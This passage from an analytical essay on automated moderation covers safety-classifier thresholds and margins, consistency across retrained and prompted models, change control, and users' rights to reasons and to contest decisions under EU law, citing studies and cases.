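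Anthropic could have reduced fallbacks faster by raising the threshold, but that would have let through more requests of every kind, including dangerous ones. Changing the labels trains the model to distinguish a patient's question about a lab result from a question about making a toxin more potent, so it can allow the first and block the second. People wrote the rule and others commented on it before the model was trained. That order also matters for legitimacy, because people can still use the written rules to tell when the classifier is wrong.

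The consultation was limited because Anthropic chose the experts, did not name them in its announcement, and kept the final decision. This is ordinary for a company deciding how to offer its own product, and most would consult less. A government agency that changed a legal boundary this way would have to publish a draft and respond to comments. The 85 percent figure counts fallbacks, not mistakes, so it doesn't measure how many dangerous requests the new version misses.

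### Blocking what is probably harmless

A diagram in Anthropic's explanation orders requests from clearly harmless to clearly harmful. Anthropic calls the band next to the dual-use requests the safety margin. Requests in this band are very likely benign, but the classifier blocks them as a precaution. The margin was very wide at launch and is now narrower.

The formula for the threshold shows why a careful operator might do this. If helping an attacker were 999 times as bad as turning away an honest student, the best threshold would be 1/1,000, and the classifier would block requests that were 99.9 percent likely to be harmless. If the attacker could cause a catastrophe, the ratio could be far higher. Anthropic also pointed out that without a broad classifier it would have had to delay the whole model for weeks or months, which would have been a loss for every user.

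It is less clear that the operator is still enforcing the same norm, because it blocks requests in the margin that it believes to be harmless. One can argue that it is, since nobody can tell which request in the margin comes from the attacker, and any enforcement under uncertainty catches some innocent people. A guard who searches every bag, for example, is enforcing a ban on weapons. But the guard returns a bag after finding nothing, while a request in the margin stays blocked without any further check.

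Airport security is a closer parallel. Governments that limited liquids in hand luggage to 100 millilitres knew that nearly all the bottles contained shampoo or water. Their scanners couldn't tell these from liquid explosives, so they made a wider rule, separate from the ban on explosives, and posted it on signs at the airport. Some airports have raised the limit since installing better scanners, much as Anthropic narrowed its margin once it had a better classifier.

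A safety margin is likewise a wider norm. An operator can often justify one, but it has to justify the wider norm itself and should publish it in plain words. "Fable 5 does not answer most questions about biology" gives people much better warning than a ban on helping to make weapons that in practice also stops students. Anthropic calls the blocked harmless requests false positives, which is true only if the norm is the narrow one. An operator can find out which norm it is applying by asking whether it lifts the block when a person proves that their request was harmless. If it does, it was enforcing the narrow norm, and otherwise the wider one.

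The penalty should follow the narrow norm in either case. Sending a student's biology question to a weaker model makes the answer a little worse, but banning the student for asking it punishes them for breaking a rule that the company knows they probably did not break. The harassment platform might decide to hide posts scoring between 0.5 and 0.9 during a wave of threats, but it shouldn't count them towards a suspension. A wider norm also needs a way to make exceptions, as licensing does for controlled drugs. Anthropic's Life Sciences Verification Program, for example, gives verified professionals access to some models with more permissive biology safeguards.

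### Changing the boundary without ambushing anyone

Every classifier needs updating, because slang changes and annotators make mistakes. For users, the important controls govern when the boundary moves and how a change affects past decisions.

The platform should freeze each version of the classifier, meaning the weights, the threshold and any prompt, and log which version decided each case. It also has to keep old versions for as long as users can appeal. Otherwise a user who appeals a removal from March will get a decision from the model released in June, which may give a different result for reasons unrelated to the post.

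A change log is useful only if it describes effects. Users learn nothing from "improved accuracy," and totals can mislead. Suppose the old and new versions each remove 5,000 posts a day, but the new one leaves up 600 posts the old one removed and removes 600 the old one left up. The total is the same, but 1,200 decisions a day have changed. Before release, staff can run both versions on the same day's posts, and reviewers can judge a sample of the changed decisions under the written rule without knowing which version removed which post. Engstrom and Ho (2019), in *Algorithmic Accountability in the Administrative State*, propose that government agencies routinely set aside a random set of cases for people to decide by hand, so that everyone can compare the machine's results with theirs. Continuing this after each update would show whether the model's decisions had drifted from those of the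 people it replaced.

The platform can use these counts to set a limit in advance, so that it doesn't have to hold a consultation every time an engineer retrains a model. If a release changes fewer than, say, 200 decisions a day and none of the published examples, the engineering team may approve it. Otherwise, a named policy official has to approve it after consulting outsiders. Engineers could split a large change into several small ones to stay under the limit, so the platform should measure each release against the last version the official approved.

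Announcing a change in advance lets users adapt, but it also helps abusers, so the notice can describe the kind of post affected without listing the words that trigger the model. If a new coded threat is spreading, staff may need to release an update the same day. They can remove such posts immediately but wait until users have had notice before counting them towards suspensions.

Re-testing a year of old removal decisions would cost the platform only about 1,800 dollars, if it has kept the posts. It removes roughly 1.8 million posts a year and pays a tenth of a cent to score each one. If the new version would have allowed a post, a reviewer can check it, restore it and cancel any warning the user received. Reviewers should start with the accounts the platform closed.

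The platform may take down an old joke that the same scan now scores at 0.94, but punishing its author would breach Fuller's requirement that rules be prospective. EU criminal law has a similar asymmetry. Under Article 49 of the Charter of Fundamental Rights, a court can't impose a heavier penalty than the one that applied at the time of the offence, but if the law later provides a lighter penalty, the lighter one applies.

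A platform need not reopen every old case when it becomes more lenient. If it decides to allow insults between public figures, its earlier removals were still correct under the old rule. But if it finds that the model had been misreading a dialect, the resulting removals were always wrong, and it owes those users a correction. The change log should therefore state whether each release changes the rule or fixes the model. An operator whose classifier defines the offence can't draw this distinction, because it has no separate rule and every release changes the definition.

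## Testing whether like cases are treated alike

A new release of a classifier can change hundreds of decisions a day even if nobody has revised the rule or fixed a mistake. Training starts some of the weights at random values and uses the labelled posts in a random order, so two runs on the same data produce slightly different models. Each model looks accurate on its own and gives the same post the same score every time. But one model removes some posts that the other would leave up, and nobody can give the affected users a reason for the difference.

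A platform can look for inconsistency by making three comparisons, and a system that does well on one may do badly on another.

| Comparison | Question for the harassment platform |
|---|---|
| A model with itself | Does a post get the same verdict a second time, or after someone changes a comma? |
| A model with an equally accurate one | Would the post have stayed up if the engineers had run the training again? |
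| One group with another | Are verdicts less predictable for posts in one dialect, or for abuse aimed at one group? |

### Three measures of disagreement

Suppose the platform's engineers train five models of similar accuracy and run them all on a sample of $n$ posts. Let $h(x) = 1$ if model $h$ removes post $x$ and $0$ if it leaves it up.

Arbitrariness is the share of posts on which at least two of the models conflict:

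$$A = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \mathbb{1}\left[\,h(x_i) \neq h'(x_i) \text{ for some pair } h, h'\,\right]$$

The symbol $\mathbb{1}$ equals 1 when the statement in brackets is true and 0 otherwise. Pairwise disagreement looks at one post and gives the share of all pairs of models that reach opposite verdicts on it. If $k$ of $M$ models remove the post, then

$$D(x) = \frac{k(M-k)}{M(M-1)/2}.$$

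Entropy, a measure of uncertainty from information theory, depends on the share $p = k/M$ of models that remove the post:

$$H(x) = -p\log_2 p - (1-p)\log_2(1-p)$$

The measure is 0 when all the models agree and 1 when they split evenly. Pairwise disagreement is the share of model pairs that conflict. Five models form ten pairs, so pairwise disagreement is 4/10 if they split 4 to 1 and 6/10 if they split 3 to 2.

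| Split | Counts towards arbitrariness? | Pairwise disagreement | Entropy (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 to 0 | No | 0 | 0 |
| 4 to 1 | Yes | 0.4 | 0.72 |
| 3 to 2 | Yes | 0.6 | 0.97 |

Arbitrariness treats the last two rows alike. It also never falls when engineers add models, because a post counts as arbitrary if even one model disagrees with the rest. Average pairwise disagreement is easier to interpret. It is the chance that two random models disagree on a random post, so it estimates the share of verdicts that another training run would change. None of the three metrics captures accuracy, since five models that all missed every threat would agree perfectly.

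### Forty versions of one classifier

Gomez, Machado and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic Arbitrariness in Content Moderation*, trained the same classifier of toxic speech 40 times, changing only the random seed, a number that fixes the random choices in training. They used RoBERTa, a language model far smaller than current ones, so their figures are now mainly of historical interest. But the design isolates a cause of disagreement that no policy could justify.

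Researchers compared 40 models with the best publicly available toxicity classifier and discarded five whose error was too high, leaving 35 of nearly equal accuracy. When they ran the 35 on four collections of statements, at least two models disagreed on 34.2 percent of the statements. On average, any two models disagreed on 8.3 percent. For a second family of models, trained on different data, the figures were 23.9 and 6.9 percent. The term for equally accurate models giving opposite answers on the same case is predictive multiplicity.

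Gomez and colleagues exaggerate when they compare the result to a judge who flips a coin in 34 percent of cases. About 24 percent of pairs of models conflict on a contested statement (8.3 divided by 34.2), which is what a split of roughly 30 to 5 would produce. Thirty-five coin flips would typically split close to 18 to 17. A platform that retrained such a model with a new seed would see about one verdict in twelve change, not one in three, though that is still a great many to change without a reason.

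The statements were also unusually hard to classify. About half were toxic, two of the collections consisted mostly of abuse without slurs or swearing, and a third was designed to fool classifiers. On that third collection, the public classifier was right 58 percent of the time, while calling every statement harmless would have been right about 56 percent of the time. Models that barely beat guessing are bound to conflict. But low accuracy doesn't explain all the conflicts. On unseen statements from the collection that supplied their training data, the retrained models averaged 85 percent accuracy and still gave conflicting verdicts on 28.6 percent of the statements.

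Gomez and colleagues tested whether the models had only inherited the disagreements of the people who labelled the data. They used two collections in which several annotators had judged the same statement, and separated the statements with a unanimous label from those with at least one dissenter. The models conflicted more often on the statements that had divided people, even though nothing in training had marked those statements as disputed. But they also conflicted on statements with a unanimous label. That group may include a few statements that other annotators would have disputed, since some statements in one collection had a single annotator. Conflict over a sarcastic reply between colleagues may reflect a real difficulty in the norm, but when models conflict over a post that every annotator calls a threat, the disagreement comes from the models.

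In Gomez and colleagues' results, misogynistic or misandrist statements received conflicting verdicts less often than racist or anti-LGBTQ ones, but the size of the gap depends on the models and the groups. In one passage, they report conflicting verdicts for 38 percent of statements about race and 20 percent of misogynistic or misandrist ones. Their detailed results for the main family of models give 35 percent for anti-LGBTQ statements and about 30 percent for misogynistic or misandrist ones. In the second family, racist statements received conflicting verdicts more than twice as often as misogynistic or misandrist ones.

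An unpredictable classifier gives some of the groups targeted by these statements less reliable protection from abuse. It can also silence members of those groups when they use words among themselves that would be insulting from an outsider. Gomez and colleagues regard any such gap between groups as discrimination, even if it can be explained, because everyone is entitled to a decision based on rules. That goes too far, because abuse of one group may rely more on coded language, and careful human reviewers would then disagree about it more often too. A fairer test is whether disagreement among models differs more between groups than disagreement among reviewers who judge the same statements.

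Suppose the harassment platform's classifier and a retrained copy are both 95 percent accurate, but the first scores a user's joke 0.93 and removes it, while the second scores it 0.71 and leaves it up. The published accuracy gives the platform no reason to prefer the verdict that removes the joke. The user also cannot discover the problem by studying the classifier alone, because multiplicity appears only when somebody compares several models.

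If the platform had defined harassment as whatever its model scored highly, each of the 35 models would have set a different ban, and the random seed would have determined which one users had to obey.

### Five readers of one rule

A platform that gives a language model its written policy doesn't have to train anything, so it avoids the arbitrary variation that comes from the random seed used in training. It still has to choose a model, and different models apply the same policy differently.

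He, Nadeem and colleagues (2025), in *Statutory Construction and Interpretation for Artificial Intelligence*, measured how often language models disagree about whether an answer complies with a rule. They took 56 rules from the principles that Anthropic published in 2023 for training Claude and reworded them as requirements, such as "Your response must be ethical and moral". Five openly available language models then judged whether the AI's answers in real conversations complied with each rule. On 20 of the 56 rules, the models were not unanimous in more than half of the conversations. They split on 94 percent of conversations when the rule required answers to "clearly recognize a right to universal equality", and on 24 percent when it required them to "discourage and oppose" torture and similar cruelty.

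The rule on equality had an average entropy of 0.81 bits. With five models, that average and the 94 percent imply that roughly half of the conversations split the models 3 to 2.

The wording may be a cause, because an answer about how to make soup neither recognizes nor denies a right to equality. One model may decide that the answer breaks the rule, while another decides that the rule doesn't apply. He and colleagues observe that the training method for which Anthropic wrote the principles has no step for checking whether a rule applies to a case.

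He and colleagues tried two remedies, both borrowed from law. The first kept the rules unchanged but gave the models twelve instructions for interpreting them, based on the canons that American judges apply to statutes. One instruction, for example, was to treat a list as complete and assume that anything missing from it was left out on purpose. They tested the instructions on the five rules that the panel disagreed on most, using 5,000 conversations.

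| Requirement on the answer | Entropy with no instruction | Entropy with the best instruction |
|---|---|---|
| Recognize a right to equality | 0.81 | 0.55 |
| Indicate a desire solely for humanity's benefit | 0.76 | 0.57 |
| Show flexibility and prefer human control | 0.64 | 0.43 |
| Avoid unsupported assumptions about the user | 0.59 | 0.40 |
| Show caution and conservative judgment | 0.56 | 0.42 |

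The best instruction removed between a quarter and a third of the entropy, leaving a good deal of disagreement. No single instruction was best for every rule, and a badly chosen one had no effect or slightly increased disagreement. On the rule about humanity's benefit, eleven of the twelve instructions created more disagreement in conversations where the models had agreed than they removed elsewhere. A platform would have to test instructions separately for each rule. Giving no instruction doesn't avoid the choice, because the models mostly leaned towards broad readings without one. A harassment ban that doesn't specify how to read "abuse" will probably be read broadly too.

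For the second remedy, He and colleagues had a small language model propose new wording for each rule, kept the versions that produced the least disagreement, and tested them on conversations the model had not seen. The judge was a single language model that read each rule in the twelve different ways, so the figures aren't comparable with those for the panel of five. On the five rules they tried, entropy fell from 0.27–0.41 to 0.02–0.10. The largest fall, from 0.413 to 0.033, came from replacing "minimize overall threats to humanity" with a requirement to prioritize actions that reduce global risks and harm.

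Rewriting was much more effective than instructions, but it could change what the rule required. A requirement to "discourage and oppose" torture became a requirement to "not promote or condone" it. The soup recipe now plainly complies, and so does an answer that describes torture with indifference. Most of the seven people who compared the two versions thought the meaning had largely survived, so such a change is easy to miss. A cruder version of the method turned a rule about long-term risks to humanity into a demand for "at least one original, sustainable, and safety-promoting song or rhyme". Anyone can check whether an answer contains a rhyme, so that rule would score better if agreement were the only measure.

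Three of the five successful rewrites turned a duty ("respect everyone's privacy") into a prohibition ("not infringe upon" it). Most cases don't raise the issue at all, and a prohibition leaves less doubt about how to judge them. The harassment ban is already a prohibition, so its difficulties lie in words such as "abuse" and "aimed at". In *Johnson* the US Supreme Court counted judges' continuing disagreement as evidence that a law was vague, and a panel of models lets drafters find such evidence easily, before the rule harms anyone.

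### Changing the prompt without changing the rule

Palla and colleagues warned that a prompt's layout can alter decisions, and tested this with GPT-4o-mini, now an old model, on 2,115 playlist requests that users of a music platform had typed and moderators had already labelled. One prompt altered the punctuation of the policy text and another shortened its phrasing. Their average accuracy over five runs was almost identical, at 0.7890 and 0.7897, but the verdicts on some requests differed. This is another case of predictive multiplicity, caused here by small changes to the prompt instead of the random seed. A team that compared only accuracy would conclude that it could use either prompt.

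A platform may not control the whole prompt. Neumann, Turk and colleagues (2026), in *It is not enough to give your moderation rules to ChatGPT*, point out that a language model also receives instructions from its developer, which take priority over the platform's moderation policy. The platform may never see those instructions. The paper presents no measurements of its own, but its argument gives platforms another reason to repeat their tests whenever the developer updates the model.

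Newer models look more consistent. For *Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?*, Majumdar, Paul and colleagues (2026) collected 4,000 posts from the social network Bluesky and gave models four versions of its moderation policy, from bare definitions of the categories to a full text of about 3,000 words. Between 95 and 96 percent of a model's decisions stayed the same as the amount of detail changed. The study varied the prompt rather than repeating one prompt, so the result is reassuring about a fairly large change in the prompt.

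But Majumdar and colleagues also found that detailed rules roughly halved the share of posts that models flagged. Both findings can be true because most posts are clearly harmless under any version of the rules, so the percentage can obscure large changes among the rest. On the harassment platform, changing 5 percent of verdicts would affect 50,000 posts a day, ten times the number the platform removes.

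A measure of stability should therefore start from the removals. Suppose two prompts each remove 5,000 of the day's million posts, and 4,000 of these are the same. The prompts disagree on 2,000 posts, so 99.8 percent of decisions are stable, but one in five of the posts removed under each prompt would have stayed up under the other.

The voting system in *Case as Judge* looks for the 16 precedents closest to a post, and sends the post to a person if none is similar enough. Its choice of precedents can be inconsistent because a language model first condenses the post into a structured summary. When general-purpose models summarised the same posts five times, the five closest precedents changed for between 7.6 and 22.6 percent of posts, depending on the model and the type of post. They never changed with a model trained only for this task and then frozen.

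A different set of precedents may not change the verdict, since eleven other cases may also vote, and overall accuracy hardly changed between runs. But the difference matters to a user whose post the system removes. If they ask which earlier decisions counted against them, they may get one list on Monday and another on Tuesday. *Case as Judge* warns that storing many near-identical cases in the library can also distort the vote, by letting one annotator's mistake outvote better precedents. Courts avoid this problem because repeating a ruling doesn't give it extra votes.

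### Human judges disagree too

A defender of classifiers can accept all of this evidence and reply that human judgment, the alternative, also varies enormously. The US asylum cases showed this among judges, and platform reviewers with two minutes per post are inconsistent too. The comparison between 35 models is also hypothetical, because a platform deploys only one of them, and that model gives identical posts the same verdict whenever they appear.

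Much of this is right. The Bluesky study includes a useful measurement of people. Two of its researchers labelled every post independently, and their agreement was high, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.813. Kappa corrects for the agreement that two people would reach by luck:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Here $p_o$ is the share of cases on which they agree and $p_e$ is the share expected by chance, so a kappa of 0 means agreement no better than chance and 1 means perfect agreement. Two of the researchers then took only the posts on which two models had given conflicting decisions, and each judged which decision was better. Their kappa was 0.27. When the conflict was over whether a post was rude or acceptable, they agreed only 40 percent of the time.

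The two kappas measure different tasks, so the difference between them is only approximate. But both suggest that people apply the policy consistently to most posts and struggle with the posts that divide models. In those conflicts over rudeness, one model tended to cite the definition of rude content and the other the exceptions to it. Such a disagreement exposes a gap in the policy that staff can fill by deciding which provision prevails, but a conflict caused by a random seed exposes no such gap.

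Other evidence suggests that models and people find the same cases hard. In *Humans and AI respond similarly to task difficulty* (2025), people and models chose between pairs of posts that contained slurs. Models matched the person's choice 84 to 97 percent of the time when the slurs differed most in offensiveness, but only 49 to 60 percent when both posts used the same slur. Only one person judged each pair, so it is unclear whether a second person would have matched the first more often than the models did. *The Gray Area* (2026), a study of Reddit, reports that a language model's predictions matched moderators' actions somewhat more often when the moderator was experienced, possibly because newer moderators are less consistent.

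People can usually tell when a case is hard, which gives them an advantage over some classifiers. *Two Uncertainties Are Not One* (2026) notes that annotators disagree about satire, reclaimed slurs and coded language, and finds that some models' confidence scores don't reflect this disagreement. Such a model may give a disputed joke a score of 0.97, and a platform that sends reviewers only posts with middling scores would never send them the joke.

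The deeper objection to the defender's reply is that the mistakes may keep falling on the same people. The philosopher Kathleen Creel and the legal scholar Deborah Hellman made it in *The Algorithmic Leviathan* (2021), on which Gomez and colleagues draw. Creel and Hellman worry that when one algorithm, or several built from the same data, is applied in many places, the same people may lose a broad range of opportunities for no good reason and have nowhere else to go. They don't think every arbitrary decision is a serious wrong. An employer who rejects an applicant for a silly reason does limited harm if other employers have different silly reasons.

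Suppose 100 users each post 20 borderline jokes, and human reviewers have a 10 percent chance of wrongly removing each one, independent of the others. They remove about 200 jokes in all, and a typical user loses one, two or three. A classifier with the same error rate could also wrongly remove 200 jokes, but all of them from ten users whose style it misclassifies. Those ten could no longer joke on the platform at all, or on any other platform that used the same classifier.

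Those ten people would find little comfort in knowing that the classifier applies the same standard to everyone. The work on random seeds strengthens their complaint, because chance helped to choose that standard, and a model trained with another seed might have misread ten different people instead.

One advantage of a classifier over tired human reviewers is that its mistakes are consistent. If it misclassifies a style, it does so every time, and staff who find the error can retrain the model and restore every affected post. No single correction will undo the reviewers' scattered mistakes. But this advantage depends on someone looking for the classifier's errors, so it supports deploying a classifier with regular tests and gives little support to deploying one without them.

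The platform can use several models to find the posts that a person should review. For example, it can run its four spare models each day on the 10,000 posts that score closest to the threshold, for about 40 dollars. If the five models disagree on 1,200 of those posts, 25 reviewers could give each one ten minutes, which is about a quarter of the 104 reviewers the platform would need to read every flagged post. This is better than choosing one of the models at random for each post. Random choice would keep any one user from losing every joke, but two people who posted the same joke might get opposite verdicts, and the only honest explanation would be chance.

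This method misses errors that all five models share. Because they were trained on the same labels, they may all misclassify posts in a dialect that the annotators misread. Creel and Hellman's warning about algorithms built from the same data applies here, and agreement among such models is weak evidence that they are right. Reviewers should therefore also read a random sample of the posts on which the models agree.

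### Tests to run before a release

Whether a consistency test is worth running depends largely on which posts it includes. A random sample would be almost all harmless posts, so the platform should draw perhaps 2,000 posts that scored near the threshold, that users appealed, or that reviewers found difficult. The test also needs some posts that every reviewer judges the same way, because disagreement is hardest to excuse on easy cases.

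| Test | What the platform does | What a failure looks like |
|---|---|---|
| Repetition | Runs the unchanged system five times on the same posts | A post is removed in one run and allowed in another |
| Rewording | Alters spelling, punctuation or dialect in posts, and layout in any prompt | Verdicts change although reviewers say the meaning has not |
| Retraining | Trains five models that differ only in random seed | The models conflict on posts that reviewers judge unanimously |
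| Groups | Repeats the measurements for each dialect and each targeted group | Models conflict more over one group's posts, and reviewers do not |
| Reading the rule | Asks several models and several reviewers to apply the written ban | They split, and staff can reduce the split only by changing what the ban covers |

A frozen classifier should give the same verdict every time in the repetition test. If it doesn't, the surrounding software has a fault, such as an old version still running on some servers. A policy-as-prompt system may fail because a language model usually chooses its words partly at random. The operator can reduce this variation by making the model always give its most probable answer. Any post whose verdict still varies should go to a person for review.

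The rewording test needs more care, because a small change can legitimately alter the verdict. Replacing one group's name with another in an insulting sentence usually leaves the insult intact, but the verdict on a reclaimed slur may properly depend on who is speaking to whom. Reviewers should confirm that each pair of posts is equivalent before anyone runs the models on them. If every reviewer reads "you lot are finished" in one dialect as banter, but the classifier flags it as harassment and allows the standard English version, the platform has found unequal treatment that it could not detect from overall accuracy.

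No law or standard fixes an acceptable level of disagreement for the retraining test, so the sensible benchmark is human disagreement. Two reviewers judge each post independently, with enough time to read the thread, and the platform compares how often they disagree with the average pairwise disagreement among the five models. Suppose the reviewers disagree on 12 percent of the difficult posts and the models on 9 percent. The models are then at least as consistent as careful people, and the remaining disagreement probably comes from the ban. If the models also disagree on 4 percent of the posts that reviewers find easy, that leaves 80 unexplained conflicts in every 2,000 easy posts. The platform should improve the labels for those kinds of post before letting the model remove them without human review.

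If the tests reveal a problem, rewriting the ban lowers the entropy of the verdicts at once, even if the new rule targets something irrelevant, such as whether a post rhymes. To check for this, staff can have reviewers apply the old and new wording to the same 2,000 posts and count the posts whose correct verdict has changed.

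## Giving reasons for a decision

Even if a platform tests its classifier on thousands of posts and finds it consistent, the author of a removed post will still ask why that post was removed. An answer might help the author write acceptable posts in future or find a mistake in the decision, or it might help a court check whether the decision was lawful. These purposes require different information, so a notice that serves one well may be useless for another.

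### Four ways to explain one removal

Suppose a user writes, "You're finished, Marta. Everyone at the club is going to hear what you did." The classifier scores the post 0.93 and the platform removes it as harassment. In fact the user and Marta belong to a chess club, and Marta has just lost a game by leaving her queen undefended. The platform could explain the removal in four ways.

| Reason given | Guiding future posts | Finding an error | Review by a court |
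|---|---|---|---|
| The norm: "abuse aimed at a particular person" | Weak, since the user had probably read it | Weak, since the user must guess what looked abusive | Identifies the rule to apply |
| The passage: "You're finished, Marta" | Fair, but may teach the user only to avoid those words | Good, since the user sees what the system misread | Gives the court something to compare with the rule |
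| A counterfactual: "Without 'You're finished', the post would have stayed up" | Good for getting a post through | Weak, unless the change ought not to matter | Evidence of how the model behaves |
| A model's rationale: "The post threatens to ruin Marta's reputation" | Good, if it is accurate | Good, since the user can deny it | Useful only if the platform stands by it |

The counterfactual explanation, which describes what would have had to be different for the decision to change, is the most precise of the four. It is also the most likely to mislead this user, who could delete two words, repost the joke and never learn that the original was allowed. The rationale is more useful because it contains a claim about the post that the chess result disproves.

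*Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability* (Huang and Grote, 2026) distinguishes giving reasons for a decision from justification, which concerns whether an organisation should be using the model at all. Experts have to establish that from the model's overall record. A letter saying that the classifier is 95 percent accurate therefore doesn't address a user's belief that their post is among the other 5 percent.

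### A refused phone contract

In the leading European case on explanations, an Austrian mobile phone operator refused a customer, identified as CK, a contract worth 10 euros a month because an automated assessment by the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet had rated her as not creditworthy. When CK asked how the agency had reached its score, it told her that it had given certain socio-demographic data "equal weighting", but it relied on trade secrecy to withhold the rest. The information it did send showed that her credit standing was very good.

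An Austrian court ruled in 2019 that CK was entitled to more information, but the authority enforcing the ruling decided that the agency had already done enough. CK challenged that decision in a Vienna court, which appointed an expert to determine what the agency had to disclose to her. The expert's list included her data, the mathematical formula, the value the agency had assigned to her for each factor, and a year of scores produced by the same formula, so that she could check what the agency told her.

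The Vienna court asked the CJEU what EU law required. In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (27 February 2025), the CJEU held that the GDPR gives people in CK's position a right to an explanation of the "procedure and principles actually applied" to their data. The explanation had to let CK understand which of her data the agency had used. Handing over an algorithm or describing every step of the calculation would not be enough, because neither would be concise and intelligible. The CJEU suggested that the Vienna court might accept an account of how far different data would have changed the result, a form of counterfactual explanation.

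The word "actually" means that an explanation written after the event must describe how the system reached its result. A clear and plausible explanation that doesn't do this is not enough. If the agency's real profiling had produced a different result from the one it described to CK, the agency had to explain the real one.

The CJEU also rejected an Austrian provision that generally denied access whenever it would compromise a trade secret. A company that believes an explanation would reveal a trade secret must instead show the information to the supervisory authority or the court, which weighs the interests case by case and decides how much, if any, the person may see.

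This right covers decisions based solely on automated processing that have legal or similarly significant effects. Removing one joke probably doesn't qualify, but closing an account that somebody earns a living from may well. Where the right applies, explaining a decision would be harder for the operator of a neural network than for a credit agency with a formula, because nobody can read principles off the weights. The operator can still truthfully describe the data the model received, the annotators' labeling guidelines, the threshold, and how the score changed when staff altered parts of the input.

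### Statements of reasons under the Digital Services Act

The harassment platform has a broader duty under Article 17 of the DSA, which applies whether a person or a classifier made the decision. Services that store users' content must give a "clear and specific statement of reasons" when they remove or demote a post, restrict payments, or suspend an account because the content is illegal or breaks their terms. The statement must cover:

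- the restriction, and where relevant its duration and territorial scope;
- the facts and circumstances the service relied on;
- any use of automated means, both in finding the content and in deciding about it;
- the law or contract term in question, with an explanation of why the content breaches it;
- the ways to challenge the decision.

Under Article 17 of the EU's Digital Services Act, a platform's statement of reasons must be as precise and specific as is reasonably possible, so that the user can challenge the decision effectively. The article exempts deceptive, high-volume commercial content, so platforms do not have to explain their decisions to spammers.

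The notice "Your post violated our harassment policy" would satisfy little of this, since it contains no facts or explanation. GFF, a German civil rights organisation, argued in a complaint against YouTube that users often couldn't tell why a post had broken the rules, or got more detail only after long delays, which left them little ability to contest a mistaken decision.

Regulators can look for boilerplate without waiting for complaints, because online platforms must send their statements of reasons to a public, machine-readable database, according to the European Commission's *General FAQ* on the Act. If the harassment platform removes 5,000 posts a day and submits the same six explanations for all of them, its statements can hardly be specific. Varied wording would be weaker evidence that they are specific, because a language model can rephrase one empty sentence 5,000 times.

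### Getting another result and showing that this one is wrong

Computer scientists have mostly designed explanations for people who accept the decision and want a different one next time, such as a loan applicant who learns that paying off a credit card would help. This is called recourse. *Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability* (Freiesleben, Meding and König, 2026) distinguishes it from contestation, in which a person maintains that the decision was wrong when it was made. The chess player is contesting the removal, so he or she has no reason to want advice on writing differently.

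Their definitions compare three verdicts on the same case. Let $y = 1$ if a post really is abuse aimed at a particular person, and $0$ if it isn't. Let $x$ be the true features the system is supposed to consider, such as the words and the thread, and $p(x)$ the true probability that a post with those features is abusive. The platform has only an estimate $\hat{p}$ of that probability and a record $\tilde{x}$ of the features, which may contain mistakes. With a threshold $\tau$, the verdicts are

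$$d^* = y, \qquad d = \begin{cases}1 & \text{if } p(x) > \tau\\ 0 & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}, \qquad \hat{d} = \begin{cases}1 & \text{if } \hat{p}(\tilde{x}) > \tau\\ 0 & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

The verdict $\hat{d}$ is the platform's actual decision. It is normatively contestable if $\hat{d} \neq d^*$, meaning that the platform decided wrongly about the post, and epistemically contestable if $\hat{d} \neq d$, meaning that the system misjudged what its own evidence supported.

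If 95 percent of posts with the same wording and thread as the chess post are real threats, and the threshold is 0.9, the classifier's removal of the post was epistemically correct, because a perfect model with the same information would also have removed it. The removal was still normatively wrong. The user can successfully contest it by producing the result of the chess game, which the model never saw, but not by criticising the model's reasoning. Freiesleben and colleagues call this overruling evidence.

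If the classifier defines the offence, as the scorer defines the score in Hart's game of scorer's discretion, then $y$ equals $\hat{d}$ for every correctly recorded post, so no such decision is normatively contestable.

Besides overruling evidence, Freiesleben and colleagues accept two grounds for reversing a decision. One is incorrect feature values, such as a record that attributes somebody else's words to the user. The other is predictive multiplicity. If 3 of 5 equally good models remove a post and 2 leave it up, at least 2 of them must be wrong about what the evidence supports, whichever verdict is correct. For $k$ removals among $M$ models, the estimated chance that a model drawn at random has misjudged the post is therefore at least

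$$\hat{\theta} = \min\left(\frac{k}{M},\ 1 - \frac{k}{M}\right).$$

The estimate is 0.4 for a 3 to 2 split and 0.2 for a 4 to 1 split. It can never exceed one half, so it can't show on its own that a removal was more likely wrong than right. It is a strong reason to have somebody read the post, but only a weak reason to restore it without reading it.

Overruling evidence seems the most useful ground for the harassment platform. A bank can't observe whether an applicant would have repaid a loan it refused, but a reviewer who learns about the chess game can usually tell whether the post was abuse. Freiesleben and colleagues prove that using additional evidence never increases the expected number of wrong decisions, provided the decision-maker weighs it correctly. That condition matters on a platform because an abuser can make up a chess club. Freiesleben and colleagues acknowledge that their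 account works best when both sides want the correct answer, and they leave open who should supply and judge the evidence when that isn't so.

### What a counterfactual can support

Freiesleben and colleagues argue that counterfactual explanations are not enough to overturn a decision. Suppose that replacing "Marta" with "mate" lowers the chess post's score from 0.93 to 0.74. The user could reasonably say that two such similar posts deserve the same verdict. If the user is right, the classifier is wrong about one of them, but the comparison doesn't show which. The difference may also be justified, because a name makes it clearer that the post is aimed at a particular person. Freiesleben and colleagues give the example of a lender that justifiably accepts an 18-year-old applicant and refuses a 17-year-old.

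They reach a similar conclusion about two other common methods, LIME and Anchors. LIME makes many small changes to the input and fits a simple formula to the resulting scores to estimate which features raised or lowered the score. Anchors searches for a set of conditions under which the verdict almost always stays the same. If LIME showed that the word "queen" raises a harassment score, engineers would have good reason to investigate, but the user's post might still be abusive. Every complicated model makes some errors, so finding one near a case doesn't settle whether the verdict in that case is right.

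Huang and Grote are somewhat more hopeful, partly because they require only enough evidence to trigger a review of a decision, not enough to overturn it. They also consider discrimination, which Freiesleben and colleagues set aside. If a job applicant learns that the system would have offered them an interview had they been white, with everything else the same, that single counterfactual is a ground for complaint. On the harassment platform, the equivalent would be a post in dialect that fails the rewording test.

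The right counterfactual is hard to obtain because a decision has many true ones and the operator usually chooses which to disclose. An employer could truthfully tell a rejected applicant that another year of experience would have helped, and omit that being white would have helped too. A search for the smallest change that flips the result can also leave out race, without any bad intent. Checking everything takes a lot of work, since a system might favour white men without favouring white applicants or male applicants overall. With $k$ characteristics there are $2^k - 1$ combinations to test, which is 3 for two characteristics and 1,023 for ten.

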